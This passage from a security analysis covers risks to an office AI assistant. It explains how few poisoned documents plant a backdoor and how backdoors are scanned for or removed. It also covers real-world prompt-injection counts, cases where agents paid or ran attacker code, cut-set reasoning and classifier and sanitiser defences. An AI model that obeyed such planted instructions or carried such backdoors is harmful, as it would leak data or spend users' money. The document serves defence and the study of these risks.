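| Chance that a random sample of 10,000 includes one of the 250 | 22% | 0.25% |

If attackers needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, a developer could protect a model by training it on more text. In a dataset of a billion documents, attackers would have to write a million and get them all included. That would take an organisation with a good deal of money, and a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten of theirs. If attackers instead need a fixed number of documents, such as 250, a larger dataset is easier to poison. One person could write that many, a random sample would almost certainly miss them, and a larger dataset includes more pages where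 strangers can post. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow.

A team can't dismiss data poisoning just because each stranger contributes a tiny part of the data. It should estimate how many documents one person could get into the dataset. For a model trained on the open web, one person could probably get in enough for a simple backdoor. Nobody has yet established how many documents it takes to plant a backdoor that makes an agent act.

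The count matters more, probably because clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so even a billion of them teach the model little about how to respond to it. This explanation fits better when the trigger is a rare string than when it is an ordinary file path or a topic.

### Protecting the dataset

The first defence is to make sure that the data hasn't changed since someone checked it. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing each item with a hash, a short code computed from the content that no longer matches if anyone alters it. The maintainers of six of the datasets they studied adopted the idea. Hashes detect changes whatever the trigger is, but they help only if the content was clean when the maintainer recorded it, so a comment that was hostile from the start passes the check. The check also rejects harmless changes. In one older dataset, 2.9 million of the images were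 still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites resize and re-encode images.

For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggested visiting pages in random order, or holding each snapshot back while moderators undo bad edits. They estimated that Wikipedia's volunteers would catch 90% of malicious edits with a delay of one day, compared with 50% after five minutes. The delay doesn't depend on the trigger either, but it does depend on moderators recognising the edit as hostile. They may miss an edit that looks like a correct but dull addition to an article few people read. A general crawl of the web has no moderators to undo bad edits during a delay.

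A developer can also record each document's source and give less weight to anonymous text. This defence also works for any trigger, and after finding one poisoned document, the developer can use the record to find others by the same poisoner. It fails when strangers can write on a trusted site, which is the weakness that Graf and colleagues studied.

Filtering depends on the trigger, or at least on poisoned documents looking odd. A filter would probably catch many of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used. But Hu and colleagues got their best results with documents that read like ordinary technical writing, where their file path wouldn't stand out. Souly and colleagues also cite a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and others in which the trigger never appeared in the training data.

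Filtering is even harder when an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents, however large the training set. If an attack needs 250 documents and a filter removes 99% of the poisoned ones, the attacker has to get 25,000 into the crawl instead of 250. That is a real obstacle, but someone with a program that writes documents could overcome it. A filter that wrongly removes only 0.1% of clean documents would also discard a million documents from a training set of a billion.

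Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, depends on the attacker reusing text. It would stop someone who pasted one comment on 250 pages, but it would do little against Hu and colleagues, who had a language model write about thousands of topics in dozens of styles. Even the gibberish documents shared almost nothing but the trigger, because each combined a different opening with different random text.

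### Searching a trained model for triggers

If the poison gets through, the developer or a customer can still look for the backdoor in the finished model. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for this. It relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training data, and that models with backdoors seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. It works in four steps:

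1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different settings. Some of this text repeats poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores them on three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece largely separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less varied, and the output differs from the normal response.
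4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but because that sample is so small, the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 20%. Someone scanning thousands of models on a public site would need a much more precise estimate.

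The scanner doesn't need to know the trigger, but it mostly assumes the trigger is a fixed string. Recovering part of the string is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also worked. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that similar-looking triggers seldom set off their backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make it harder to find.

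The last step also requires some idea of what harm to look for. The researchers used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and a backdoor that misuses an email tool would need a third measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, so the firm couldn't use it on a commercial model whose weights are secret. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

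Triggers based on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responded to people who sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated by the model was related to the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner's first step would produce little that its later steps could use, though it wasn't a test of the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger based on meaning. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses further training to get the poisoned model to state its own trigger.

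### Removing a backdoor from the weights

If the firm finds the stranger's invoice address in an employee's memory, somebody can read the entry, delete it and check that it is gone. Recovery also includes finding every copy, which may take longer, but each copy is text in a known kind of place.

Developers cannot simply delete a backdoor from a model, because its effect is spread across weights the model also uses for everything else. Deleting the poisoned documents from the dataset protects the next model but does not fix the current one. The most dependable remedy is to retrain the model without those documents, which is very expensive and requires the developer to know which ones to leave out.

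Further training on clean data is a cheaper but unreliable way to remove a backdoor. In the language-switching experiment by Souly and colleagues, it weakened the backdoor slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. Hu and colleagues found that clean post-training left their backdoor almost intact. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite 2024 work by Hubinger and others in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors and one made them harder to detect.

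Researchers have also tried to disable the parts of a model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes an attempt on models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The researchers found internal features that almost perfectly indicated whether the trigger was present, but those features didn't necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features did suppress the response. However, the researchers knew the trigger and could compare the model's behaviour with and without it. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell a repaired model from one that still has the backdoor.

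The firm itself can replace the model, provided the new one didn't learn from the same poisoned text. The new model would still load the stranger's address from memory, and clearing the memory alone would leave a backdoor in the old model's weights.

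## Ranking risks without a list of attackers

The office assistant's map pairs eight sources with five sinks, and the firm can't work on all 40 pairs at once. Security teams often rank risks by multiplying the likelihood of each attack by the damage it would do. The firm can estimate the damage from a leaked salary spreadsheet, but without knowing its attackers it has little evidence of how likely the leak is. The closest thing to a measurement of that likelihood is a count of hostile text already online.

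### Counts of hostile pages

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Software first looked for phrases common in known injections. Gemini, Google's language model, then judged whether each phrase belonged in the surrounding text, and people checked the results. The last two steps were necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles about prompt injection.

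Many of the real injections were pranks, advertising or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. A few were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files, and Google thought most of these were crude experiments by individual site owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts, so the rise could have been from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

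For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases and confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The most common injection told the AI system to return random numbers, and site owners had written many others to protect personal data or copyright. Even with pages from two other search services included, at most 151 contained destructive commands or instructions to extract secrets. If all 151 had come from Common Crawl, the rate would be about one page in eight million.

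The rate therefore depends on what counts as hostile. Another 1,257 pages promoted a product, a source or a job applicant. These pages could mislead an employee who asks the assistant to suggest a supplier, though they wouldn't delete anyone's files.

Other studies collected examples without estimating a rate. Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten injections that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites by searching for known phrases. One told agents with payment tools to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another told them to credit an article's author and recommend his consulting work. Sewani takes shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, as 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, but people copying published examples would produce the same pattern. Help Net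 Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by the security company Zscaler, describes two campaigns that put instructions for AI agents in web pages. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and told agents to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents that it was the genuine site. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and no real money, and tested it with 26 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Llama paid for the licence on the first site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the fake DeBank site as genuine, but only in tests that left out the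 real one.

Four in 26 is 15%, but that isn't the chance that the firm's assistant would pay, because the assistant runs on one model, which may be very vulnerable to this page or hardly vulnerable.

ilSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* reports a later count by Signals Corps, which examined 217 million responses from a 2026 crawl. Nearly 8,000 sites sent AI systems messages in their headers, the technical fields that accompany a page. Signals Corps included harmless messages and counted sites instead of pages, so the apparently much higher rate doesn't show a rise from the earlier eight per million.

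Hostile text seems to be far more common in packages made for agents. Matsuoka cites a 2026 study of 98,380 public skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 1,600 per million, and attributed just over half of them to one actor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that OX Security found prompt injection or hostile tool descriptions in 26% of the skills it had flagged as suspicious, so that figure isn't a rate for all skills.

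Most rows of the office assistant's map have no count. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, and nobody outside the firm can search its mail, calendars, shared drive or memory. A site can also show hostile text only to AI agents and give the archive a clean page. Searches for known phrases miss unusual wording, and they would miss a corrupted fact, such as a false address for invoices, because it contains no instruction. Yet corrupted facts were the most effective planted content in tests by Li and colleagues.

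### The chance of meeting a hostile page

If the assistant opens 20 pages a day for each of the firm's 200 employees, it reads a million pages in a year of 250 working days. Suppose that one page in a million is hostile and that the assistant comes across pages at random. The chance of at least one encounter in a year is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63, or about 63%

If 3% of encounters succeed, each page has a 0.00000003 chance of causing a successful attack. The chance of at least one success is:

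1 − (1 − 0.00000003)^1,000,000 = 0.03, or about 3%

Multiplying 63% by 3% would give 1.9%, which is too low because it ignores years with more than one encounter.

The 3% is close to a measured figure. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 different injections. The models followed the injections in 3.9% of the runs that used plain text and 1.1% of the runs that used the page's full code. The second rate was lower partly because the code showed that the injected text was hidden, though some models also failed to handle the longer input. The models had no tools, so the rate for harmful actions could be different.

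With eight hostile pages per million and a success rate of 3.9%, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is about 27%. If only the most dangerous pages are counted, at one in eight million, the chance falls to 0.5%. The difference comes entirely from whether a request for random numbers counts as an attack.

The 9,676 hostile pages were also clustered on only 285 sites, and about two-thirds of those with an archived copy from a year earlier already carried an injection then. A firm that regularly visits one of these sites will encounter hostile pages many times, while most firms never will, so the average may be accurate and still describe hardly any firm.

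### When the attacker chooses the page

The calculation treats the assistant's reading as a random sample of the web, but an attacker can put text where agents will find it while doing their tasks. The fake Python documentation contained search terms for the library and its error messages. If the assistant lands on a page like this ten times in a million visits while working for employees, the expected number of encounters rises from 1 to 11. The chance of at least one success rises from 3% to about 28%, even though the share of hostile pages on the web has hardly changed.

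Targeting can also make each encounter more likely to succeed. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* describes Pandex's experiment with llms.txt files, which companies write to tell AI agents how to use their products. Pandex checked 8,565 of these files and found 237 faulty references to software packages, including some to packages that didn't exist. The researchers published test packages that reported back when an agent ran them, and the first report arrived within four minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 ran the code in 30% of tests and two OpenAI models in at least 90%. The agents were following a company's own documentation to do what the user had asked, so a success rate measured on crude injections would not have predicted their behaviour.

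For incoming mail, it hardly matters how rare hostile text is elsewhere, because a stranger can write to the firm directly. Suppose the persistent sender sends fifty emails, each with an independent 3% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 0.78, or about 78%

A 3% success rate gives a 3% yearly risk from random browsing and a 78% risk from one determined sender who sends fifty emails. The second figure is only a rough guide, since all fifty emails go to the same model and the sender may learn from the replies. The firm can use web counts to compare untargeted attacks with each other, but it shouldn't treat a low count as an upper limit on the risk from sources that strangers can deliberately target.

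### Evidence levels

A team that ranks risks by past incidents also has to know which reports describe real incidents. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), attributes "financial losses" to the campaigns Zscaler reported, but the only agent payments Zscaler reported were in its own tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some money, but according to SC Media, no payment matched the amount the site requested.

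Matsuoka's evidence levels prevent this kind of mistake. Below controlled tests (A), behaviour in real products (B) and confirmed incidents (C), there is a level D for claims that no reproducible observation supports. Level C also covers a deployed item that someone has confirmed as malicious by observing its behaviour, even if it has harmed nobody. Matsuoka grades each step of an attack separately. By his definitions, the first Zscaler campaign would get three different grades:

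| Claim | Level |
|---|---|
| A live website carries hidden payment instructions for agents | C |
| An agent running on certain models pays after reading them | A |
| A real user's agent has paid | D |

A case in TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* also has steps at different levels of evidence. The company Forever Security says it found a hostile instruction file for agents in a customer's Downloads folder and stopped the attack before it did much damage. If the company's account is right, the file is level C evidence. The researchers reproduced the attack with Codex and Claude Code, so there is also test evidence that agents obey such a file. They assume a compromised website put the file there but couldn't confirm it, so that step is level D.

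The grades for separate steps don't combine into a grade for the whole attack. Evidence for every step shows that an attack is feasible, but Matsuoka assigns level C to the complete attack only if somebody has observed it from start to finish. He also warns that a step's success rate can change when it follows another step.

A low level of evidence doesn't mean an attack is unlikely. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney tested hidden instructions on an unguarded email summariser in a laboratory, which is level A evidence. The result applies directly to the office assistant's mail row, but it doesn't measure how many such emails people send. If the firm waited for level C evidence before protecting that row, somebody would first have to fall victim to the attack, and they might not notice it.

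### Closing every path to a harm

The firm can also rank controls by which attack paths they close, without knowing how likely any attack is. An attack graph shows which conditions an attack needs together and which are alternatives. A cut set is a group of conditions that the defender can block to close every path to a harm. The set is minimal if leaving any one of them unblocked would leave a path open.

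Suppose the firm wants to stop a stranger from obtaining confidential text, such as the salary spreadsheet. By the routes on its map, an attack needs all of the following:

- hostile text enters through one of the eight sources
- the assistant has access to the confidential text
- the assistant follows the hostile text
- the confidential text leaves through outgoing mail, a calendar entry with an outside guest, a web request, or a reply that contains an outside link or image

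Memory is the fifth sink on the map, but it isn't an exit, because anything saved there still has to leave through one of the other four. Write *I* for a source, *S* for access to the confidential text, *F* for following the hostile text and *X* for an exit. With ∨ meaning "or" and ∧ meaning "and", the harm is:

(*I*₁ ∨ … ∨ *I*₈) ∧ *S* ∧ *F* ∧ (*X*₁ ∨ *X*₂ ∨ *X*₃ ∨ *X*₄)

Eight sources and four exits make 32 paths. There are four minimal cut sets: all eight sources, *S* alone, *F* alone, and all four exits. Blocking only some of the sources and some of the exits isn't enough, because each remaining source still has a path to each remaining exit.

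Blocking all eight sources would leave the assistant with nothing to read. Denying it access to confidential text would close every path, but an assistant that can't read its user's mail isn't much use. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never follow hostile text. The remaining option is to control the exits. The firm could require approval for outgoing mail and outside guests, restrict web requests, and strip outside links and images from replies and internal messages.

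These controls would close all 32 paths, whatever wording the attacker uses. Controlling only three of the four exits would give less than three-quarters of the protection. If replies can still load outside images, every source still has a path to the stranger, and an attacker who can't use mail can try an image instead.

Matsuoka applies the same method to a much larger harm, in which a dormant instruction makes many agents destroy data at once. The instruction might spread in a model or skill that many firms install, through memory after installation, or from one agent to another. Checking every model and skill before release closes only the first route. The first two routes also need a trigger that reaches many agents, so blocking both mass triggers and agent-to-agent spread closes all three.

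He also distinguishes between conditions that ordinary software can block and conditions that depend on judging what a text means. Software outside the model can block the sending of an email or the deletion of a backup, no matter what the model has read. A list of permissions that the model itself interprets doesn't guarantee this.

Each harm needs its own cut set:

| Harm | Sinks involved | Cut the firm could enforce |
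|---|---|---|
| A stranger obtains confidential text | Mail, calendar edits, web requests and replies | Controls on all four |
| The assistant cancels an employee's meetings | Calendar edits | Approval for cancellations, or a tested way to restore the calendar |
| The assistant recommends a supplier who planted the recommendation | Replies | None, if the assistant is to keep making recommendations |

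Being able to restore data is enough protection against the cancelled meetings, because the harm is then only temporary. It doesn't help once a stranger has the salary spreadsheet, because the firm can't undo the leak. For the planted recommendation, the firm can only reduce the risk, for example by having employees compare suppliers before they buy.

A cut set closes every path only if the map is complete and the controls never fail. If the firm connects the assistant to the expenses system and forgets to add the new sink to the map, the controls on the four old exits will still work but will no longer close every path. Controls can also fail, for example when an employee approves an email without reading it.

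### Why severity alone is not enough

If a firm distrusted every estimate of likelihood and ranked its risks by severity alone, nearly every source on the map would get the same rank, because nearly all of them could lead to the worst harm. The firm would also have no reason to stop spending. After it controlled the four exits, someone could still imagine a flaw in one of the controls or a backdoor in the model, and the possible loss would be as large as before. The firm would then have nothing left to spend on smaller harms that happen more often.

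Severity is a good basis for deciding which harms need a cut set, because the firm can at least estimate it. A low estimate of likelihood means little if an attacker can choose the page and the moment. To decide how much to spend, the firm can ask how likely an attack would have to be for a control to pay for itself.

Suppose a leak would cost the firm 400 days of staff time, and the exit controls cost 20 days a year and stop nine attacks in ten. These numbers are invented. The controls pay for themselves if the yearly chance of a leak without them is at least:

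20 / (0.9 × 400) = 0.056, or about 6%

Random browsing gave only a 3% chance of success. But if the persistent sender has a 78% chance, one such sender every 13 years would be enough to justify the controls.

Now suppose the firm could spend another 20 days a year on screening incoming content, and that this would stop every attack that gets past the exit controls. Since only one attack in ten does, the screening pays for itself only if the yearly chance of a leak without any controls is at least:

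20 / (0.1 × 400) = 0.5, or 50%

A firm that thinks attacks are less likely than that has a reason to stop after the exit controls, even though a leak would be just as severe.

This works only if the firm can put an upper limit on the loss. If a leak could close the firm, almost any chance of one would justify almost any spending, and the original problem returns. It is then better to remove the assistant's access to those files, which is somewhat less convenient but prevents any attacker from reaching them through the assistant.

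## Screening content before the model acts on it

The last calculation assumed that screening would stop every attack that got past the exit controls. In practice, screening misses some attacks and sometimes interferes with harmless text. There are three main kinds of screening. A classifier scores a piece of text, and the program around the model withholds the text if the score is too high. A sanitiser removes the suspect parts and passes on the rest. Developers can also train the model itself to ignore instructions that arrive in data. None of these depends on who wrote the text, which suits a firm that can't identify its attackers.

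### Classifiers that flag suspect text

A classifier sits between the tools and the model, so a firm can add one without changing either. Most are small language models that developers have trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. DeFuse, which Szczepaniak and colleagues built to find delayed instructions, is simpler and works in four steps:

1. It cuts a document into overlapping windows of 15 words, each starting five words after the one before.
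2. It turns each window into a list of 384 numbers based on the words in it.
3. It scores each list with a formula fitted to examples of delayed instructions and ordinary emails.
4. It gives the document the score of its most suspicious window.

Screening a short document takes about a millisecond. Splitting the text into windows prevents a long email from diluting one hostile sentence, and it shows a reviewer which words triggered the alert.

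A classifier's results depend heavily on the kind of text it reads. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers on the outputs of an agent's tools. One source was AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. To ensure the outputs were harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without an attacker or a language model. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a classifier flags, ranged from zero to over 90%.

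A classifier called PIGuard gave its maximum risk score to a message confirming a password change. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless outputs in AgentDojo, enough to interrupt 59.8% of the tasks, since one task often uses several outputs. Another classifier, ProtectAI v2, flagged 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, so a firm that tested it only on emails would have underestimated how often it flags other harmless content.

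Catch rates varied just as much. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, an older collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data had included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. A classifier from Horizon-Labs, trained on text that resembled tool outputs, did best on the agent tests, catching 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in a customer service simulation. Liu concludes that classifiers work on text similar in form to their training examples, so the office assistant's owners should test a classifier on their own mail, calendar entries and tool outputs before buying it.

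### Sanitisers that remove the suspect parts

Blocking a 50-page report because of one sentence also withholds the rest of it. A sanitiser tries to avoid this by removing only part of the text. The simplest kind removes text that a person wouldn't see, such as the size-one white text in Bargury's document. Ordinary code can do this without judging what the words mean, but it doesn't remove visible instructions.

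Datta and colleagues designed their sanitiser, SONAR, to remove visible ones too. It uses a small model that estimates whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or has nothing to do with it. A revenue figure is neutral towards the request "summarise this document", while a sentence telling the assistant to do something else instead tends to contradict it. For each sentence *i*, SONAR calculates *c*ᵢ, the probability that the sentence contradicts the user's request, and *a*ᵢ, which measures how far the request supports the sentence. It then combines them:

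*q*ᵢ = *z*(*c*ᵢ) − *z*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *z* is the distance from the document's average, in standard deviations. SONAR marks a sentence for removal if its *q*ᵢ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above that average, or if the sentence reads like a command. It also removes neighbouring sentences that conflict with the request or are closely related to a marked one, then joins the remaining sentences in their original order.

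Comparing each sentence with its own document helps because a technical manual and a chatty email have different normal scores. But some sentence always scores highest, and SONAR removes at least one even when it finds nothing suspicious. On clean text, this lowered the models' performance on the user's task by about four percentage points on average. In a short email, the missing sentence could be the one with the meeting time.

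SONAR kept attack success close to zero on one set of general instructions. It did worse on code, where 15.0% of attacks succeeded, though the next-best defence let through 36.5%. Datta and colleagues also tried a sanitiser that had a language model paraphrase the text, but the model carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. SONAR's model only produces scores, so attackers can't get it to carry out a task, but they can try to lower the scores. The researchers tested several such attacks, and at most 2.4% succeeded. But their mathematically optimised attack targeted only the contradiction score, and they accept that a more sophisticated attacker might do better.

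### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

A model that ignored every instruction in a tool's output would be safe from many injections, but it would not be very useful. For example, if an employee asks the assistant to change a password, the website may tell it to enter a code from the employee's inbox. Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) found in *RAISED* that models trained with earlier methods sometimes stopped at such a step and asked the user for the code, even when told to finish the job alone. Their training had penalised them for following hostile instructions in tool outputs but given them little practice at following legitimate ones.

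RAISED trains a model against a frozen copy of itself:

1. The frozen copy invents small tasks with working tools, including many that require the agent to follow guidance from a tool.
2. It solves them, and a program records the probabilities it gave to each possible next token.
3. It writes injections and inserts them into some of the tool outputs.
4. The copy in training learns to produce the recorded probabilities whether or not the injection is there.

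In symbols, training makes this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ *D*(*q*ᵢ ‖ *p*ᵢ)

At position *i* in the solution, *q*ᵢ is the frozen copy's set of probabilities after reading the clean text, and *p*ᵢ is the trained copy's set after reading text that may contain an injection. *D* measures how far apart the two sets are and is zero when they match. The trained copy therefore learns to continue as if the injection were missing, while the legitimate guidance still affects what it does.

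The table gives results on AgentDojo for Gemma-4-12B, a model whose weights anyone can download. SecAlign++ is an earlier training method, and Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier made by Meta.

| Defence | User tasks completed, no attack (%) | User tasks completed under attack (%) | Attacks that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 |
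| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but the agent then completed fewer of its users' tasks, probably because the withheld outputs also contained things it needed. RAISED stopped more attacks and let the agent complete more tasks than Prompt Guard 2 did. However, the attacks were fixed in advance and weren't tailored to the target model. A firm that rents a commercial model also can't retrain it this way, so it has to rely on the supplier's training.

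### Results on delayed instructions

Many of these defences were developed against instructions that take effect immediately. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three released classifiers on instructions that wait for a cue, then retrained the classifiers on examples of them. They measured how many of these instructions the classifiers caught in a set of documents at a 1% false positive rate, and how many attacks would still have succeeded against an agent running on Llama-3.3-70B.

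| Classifier | Caught in documents, as released (%) | Attacks still succeeding, as released (%) | Caught in documents, retrained (%) | Attacks still succeeding, retrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.3 | – | 34.3 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 52.7 | 22.7 | 87.8 | 7.5 |
| PIGuard | 40.5 | 31.7 | 89.5 | 8.1 |
| PIShield | 13.4 | 9.7 | 99.2 | 29.2 |
| DeFuse | – | – | 99.6 | 25.8, or 3.0 with 5% false positives |

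No released classifier caught more than 52.7% of the delayed instructions in documents, partly because of where the makers had set the thresholds. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) distinguishes between a classifier's ability to rank hostile text above harmless text and its usefulness in deciding what to block. Prompt Guard 2 ranked the documents well, but at its default threshold it flagged only 16.5% of the delayed instructions.

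Retraining cut attack success from 34.3% to about 8% for Prompt Guard 2 and PIGuard. DeFuse cut it to 3.0%, but only with a threshold that allowed 5% false positives. The researchers couldn't set a threshold for 1% false positives because DeFuse gave too many harmless tool outputs nearly the maximum score. The nearest stricter threshold gave 0.1% false positives but let 25.8% of attacks succeed.

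PIShield, which reads the internal activity of a language model, was the worst of the released classifiers on documents and the best on the agent's traffic. Its poor result after retraining is hard to interpret because the researchers retrained it on shorter texts than they tested it on. Either way, a classifier's score on documents was a poor predictor of how well it would protect an agent in use.

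Training the model itself worked better against immediate attacks than delayed ones. Meta-SecAlign-70B stopped every immediate attack, but its rate for delayed instructions was 11.8%, compared with just over 27% for the same model without that training. (The 34.3% in the table comes from a smaller set of test runs, so it isn't the right comparison.) Further training on delayed examples lowered this only to 9.6%. The retrained classifiers did worse than Meta-SecAlign-70B on immediate attacks: 12.9% got past Prompt Guard 2 and 8.0% got past PIGuard. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that a condition such as "when the user says thanks" helps an instruction get past a model's training, but also makes the sentence longer and easier for a classifier to recognise. They take this as a reason to use both defences.

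The classifier figures are probably optimistic. The researchers worked from recordings of an undefended agent and counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged anything in that run, so they did not measure how many ordinary tasks the classifier would have interrupted. The training and test instructions also came from the same generator. On triggers, payloads and sentence patterns absent from its training data, DeFuse caught 88.0% with a 4.7% false positive rate. The researchers did not test it against an attacker who knows it looks for conditional wording and rephrases the condition to avoid detection.

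### Why long documents cause false alarms

DeFuse flags a document if any one of its windows looks hostile, so a long document has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each of *N* harmless windows has probability *p* of raising one, and the windows are independent, the chance for the whole document is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

A 2,000-word document with a planted instruction has 402 windows. If *p*, the chance of a false alarm in each window, is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in the whole document is about 98%. To keep the chance for the whole document at 1%, *p* would have to be about 0.0025%.

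The tests showed the same effect. At one fixed threshold, DeFuse flagged 6.4% of harmless 20-word documents and every harmless 2,000-word document. A threshold that gave about 5% false positives on emails gave 83.9% on full-length government reports. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore recommend setting the threshold by document length. The firm would need at least two thresholds, one for emails and one for the long reports on its shared drive.

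Retraining can cause false alarms. After three rounds of training, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 47% of harmless Wikipedia text and PIGuard flagged 39%. Prompt Guard 2 flagged no more than 3% of the text from any other source. Its overall score improved slightly during the same training, so a team that looked only at the average would have chosen the worse version. It is safer to check false positives separately for each row of the map.

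### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose the office assistant reads a million documents a year, 100 of them are hostile, and a classifier catches 97% of the hostile ones. The table compares two false-positive rates, assuming a person needs three minutes to check each alarm.

| | 5% false positives | 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents flagged | 97 | 97 |
| Harmless documents flagged | 49,995 | 1,000 |
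| Share of alarms that are real | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| False alarms per working day | 200 | 4 |
| Hours needed to check every alarm | 2,505 | 55 |

Even the better classifier raises about ten false alarms for every hostile document it catches, because harmless documents outnumber hostile ones by 9,999 to 1. A lower false-positive rate would improve that ratio, but catching all 100 hostile documents instead of 97 would hardly change it.

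The table overstates the benefit of the stricter setting, because lowering the false-positive rate means raising the threshold, which normally lets more attacks through, as it did with DeFuse. If the classifier caught only 25 hostile documents at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the firm would have 1,000 false alarms for 25 real ones and would miss the other 75 hostile documents.

Showing that a classifier achieves a false positive rate of 0.1% also takes a lot of harmless text. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries to set thresholds for at most 1% false positives. A classifier that raised no alarms on 100 harmless documents could still have a false positive rate of nearly 3%. The firm would need about 3,000 harmless documents with no alarms to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 0.1%.

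### Blocking, quarantine and human review

Automatic blocking with a 5% false-alarm rate would give each of the 200 employees an average of one false alarm per working day. Many tasks use several documents, and a task that uses ten would have a 40% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, compared with 1% at the stricter setting. Employees would soon ask for a way round the classifier. Blocking makes sense only when false alarms are rare or the blocked text is easy to do without.

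Quarantine means keeping a flagged item out of the model's context until somebody releases it. It works well when nobody is waiting for the item, as with notes for the assistant's memory. If each employee's assistant saved one note a week, the firm would have about 10,000 notes a year, and a 5% false-positive rate would put two a day into quarantine. The firm could accept that rate for memory but limit it to 0.1% for web pages, where a delay stops the employee's work. The higher rate is also easier to justify because one bad note in memory can affect many later sessions.

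At a 5% false alarm rate, checking every alarm would be more than a full-time job for one person, and the reviewer would see about 515 harmless documents for each hostile one. Most people would start approving documents without reading them. At 0.1%, the work would take about seven days a year. The reviewer should see the raw text with the suspicious words marked, because the normal view of an email may not show the part that caused the alarm.

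### Scanning text when it enters

In a delayed attack, the best time to look for the instruction is when it arrives, because the program can still identify the text as coming from outside. If a user's later "thanks" triggers the attack, a classifier that checks only new messages would find nothing malicious in it. Szczepaniak and colleagues therefore argue for scanning retrieved text before it enters the context.

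The firm should scan each email before the assistant reads it. It should also scan any note before the assistant saves it, because the model may have reworded the email. DeFuse could check both. SONAR is less suitable because it compares text with the user's current request. When someone uploads a file to the shared drive, there is no request to compare it with, and the employee's request for the stranger's email about invoices is only to summarise it.

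A plain falsehood can get past either tool. A wrong address for invoices contains no instruction, so a classifier trained to find instructions has nothing to detect. To catch the error, the firm would have to compare the address with a record it already trusts.

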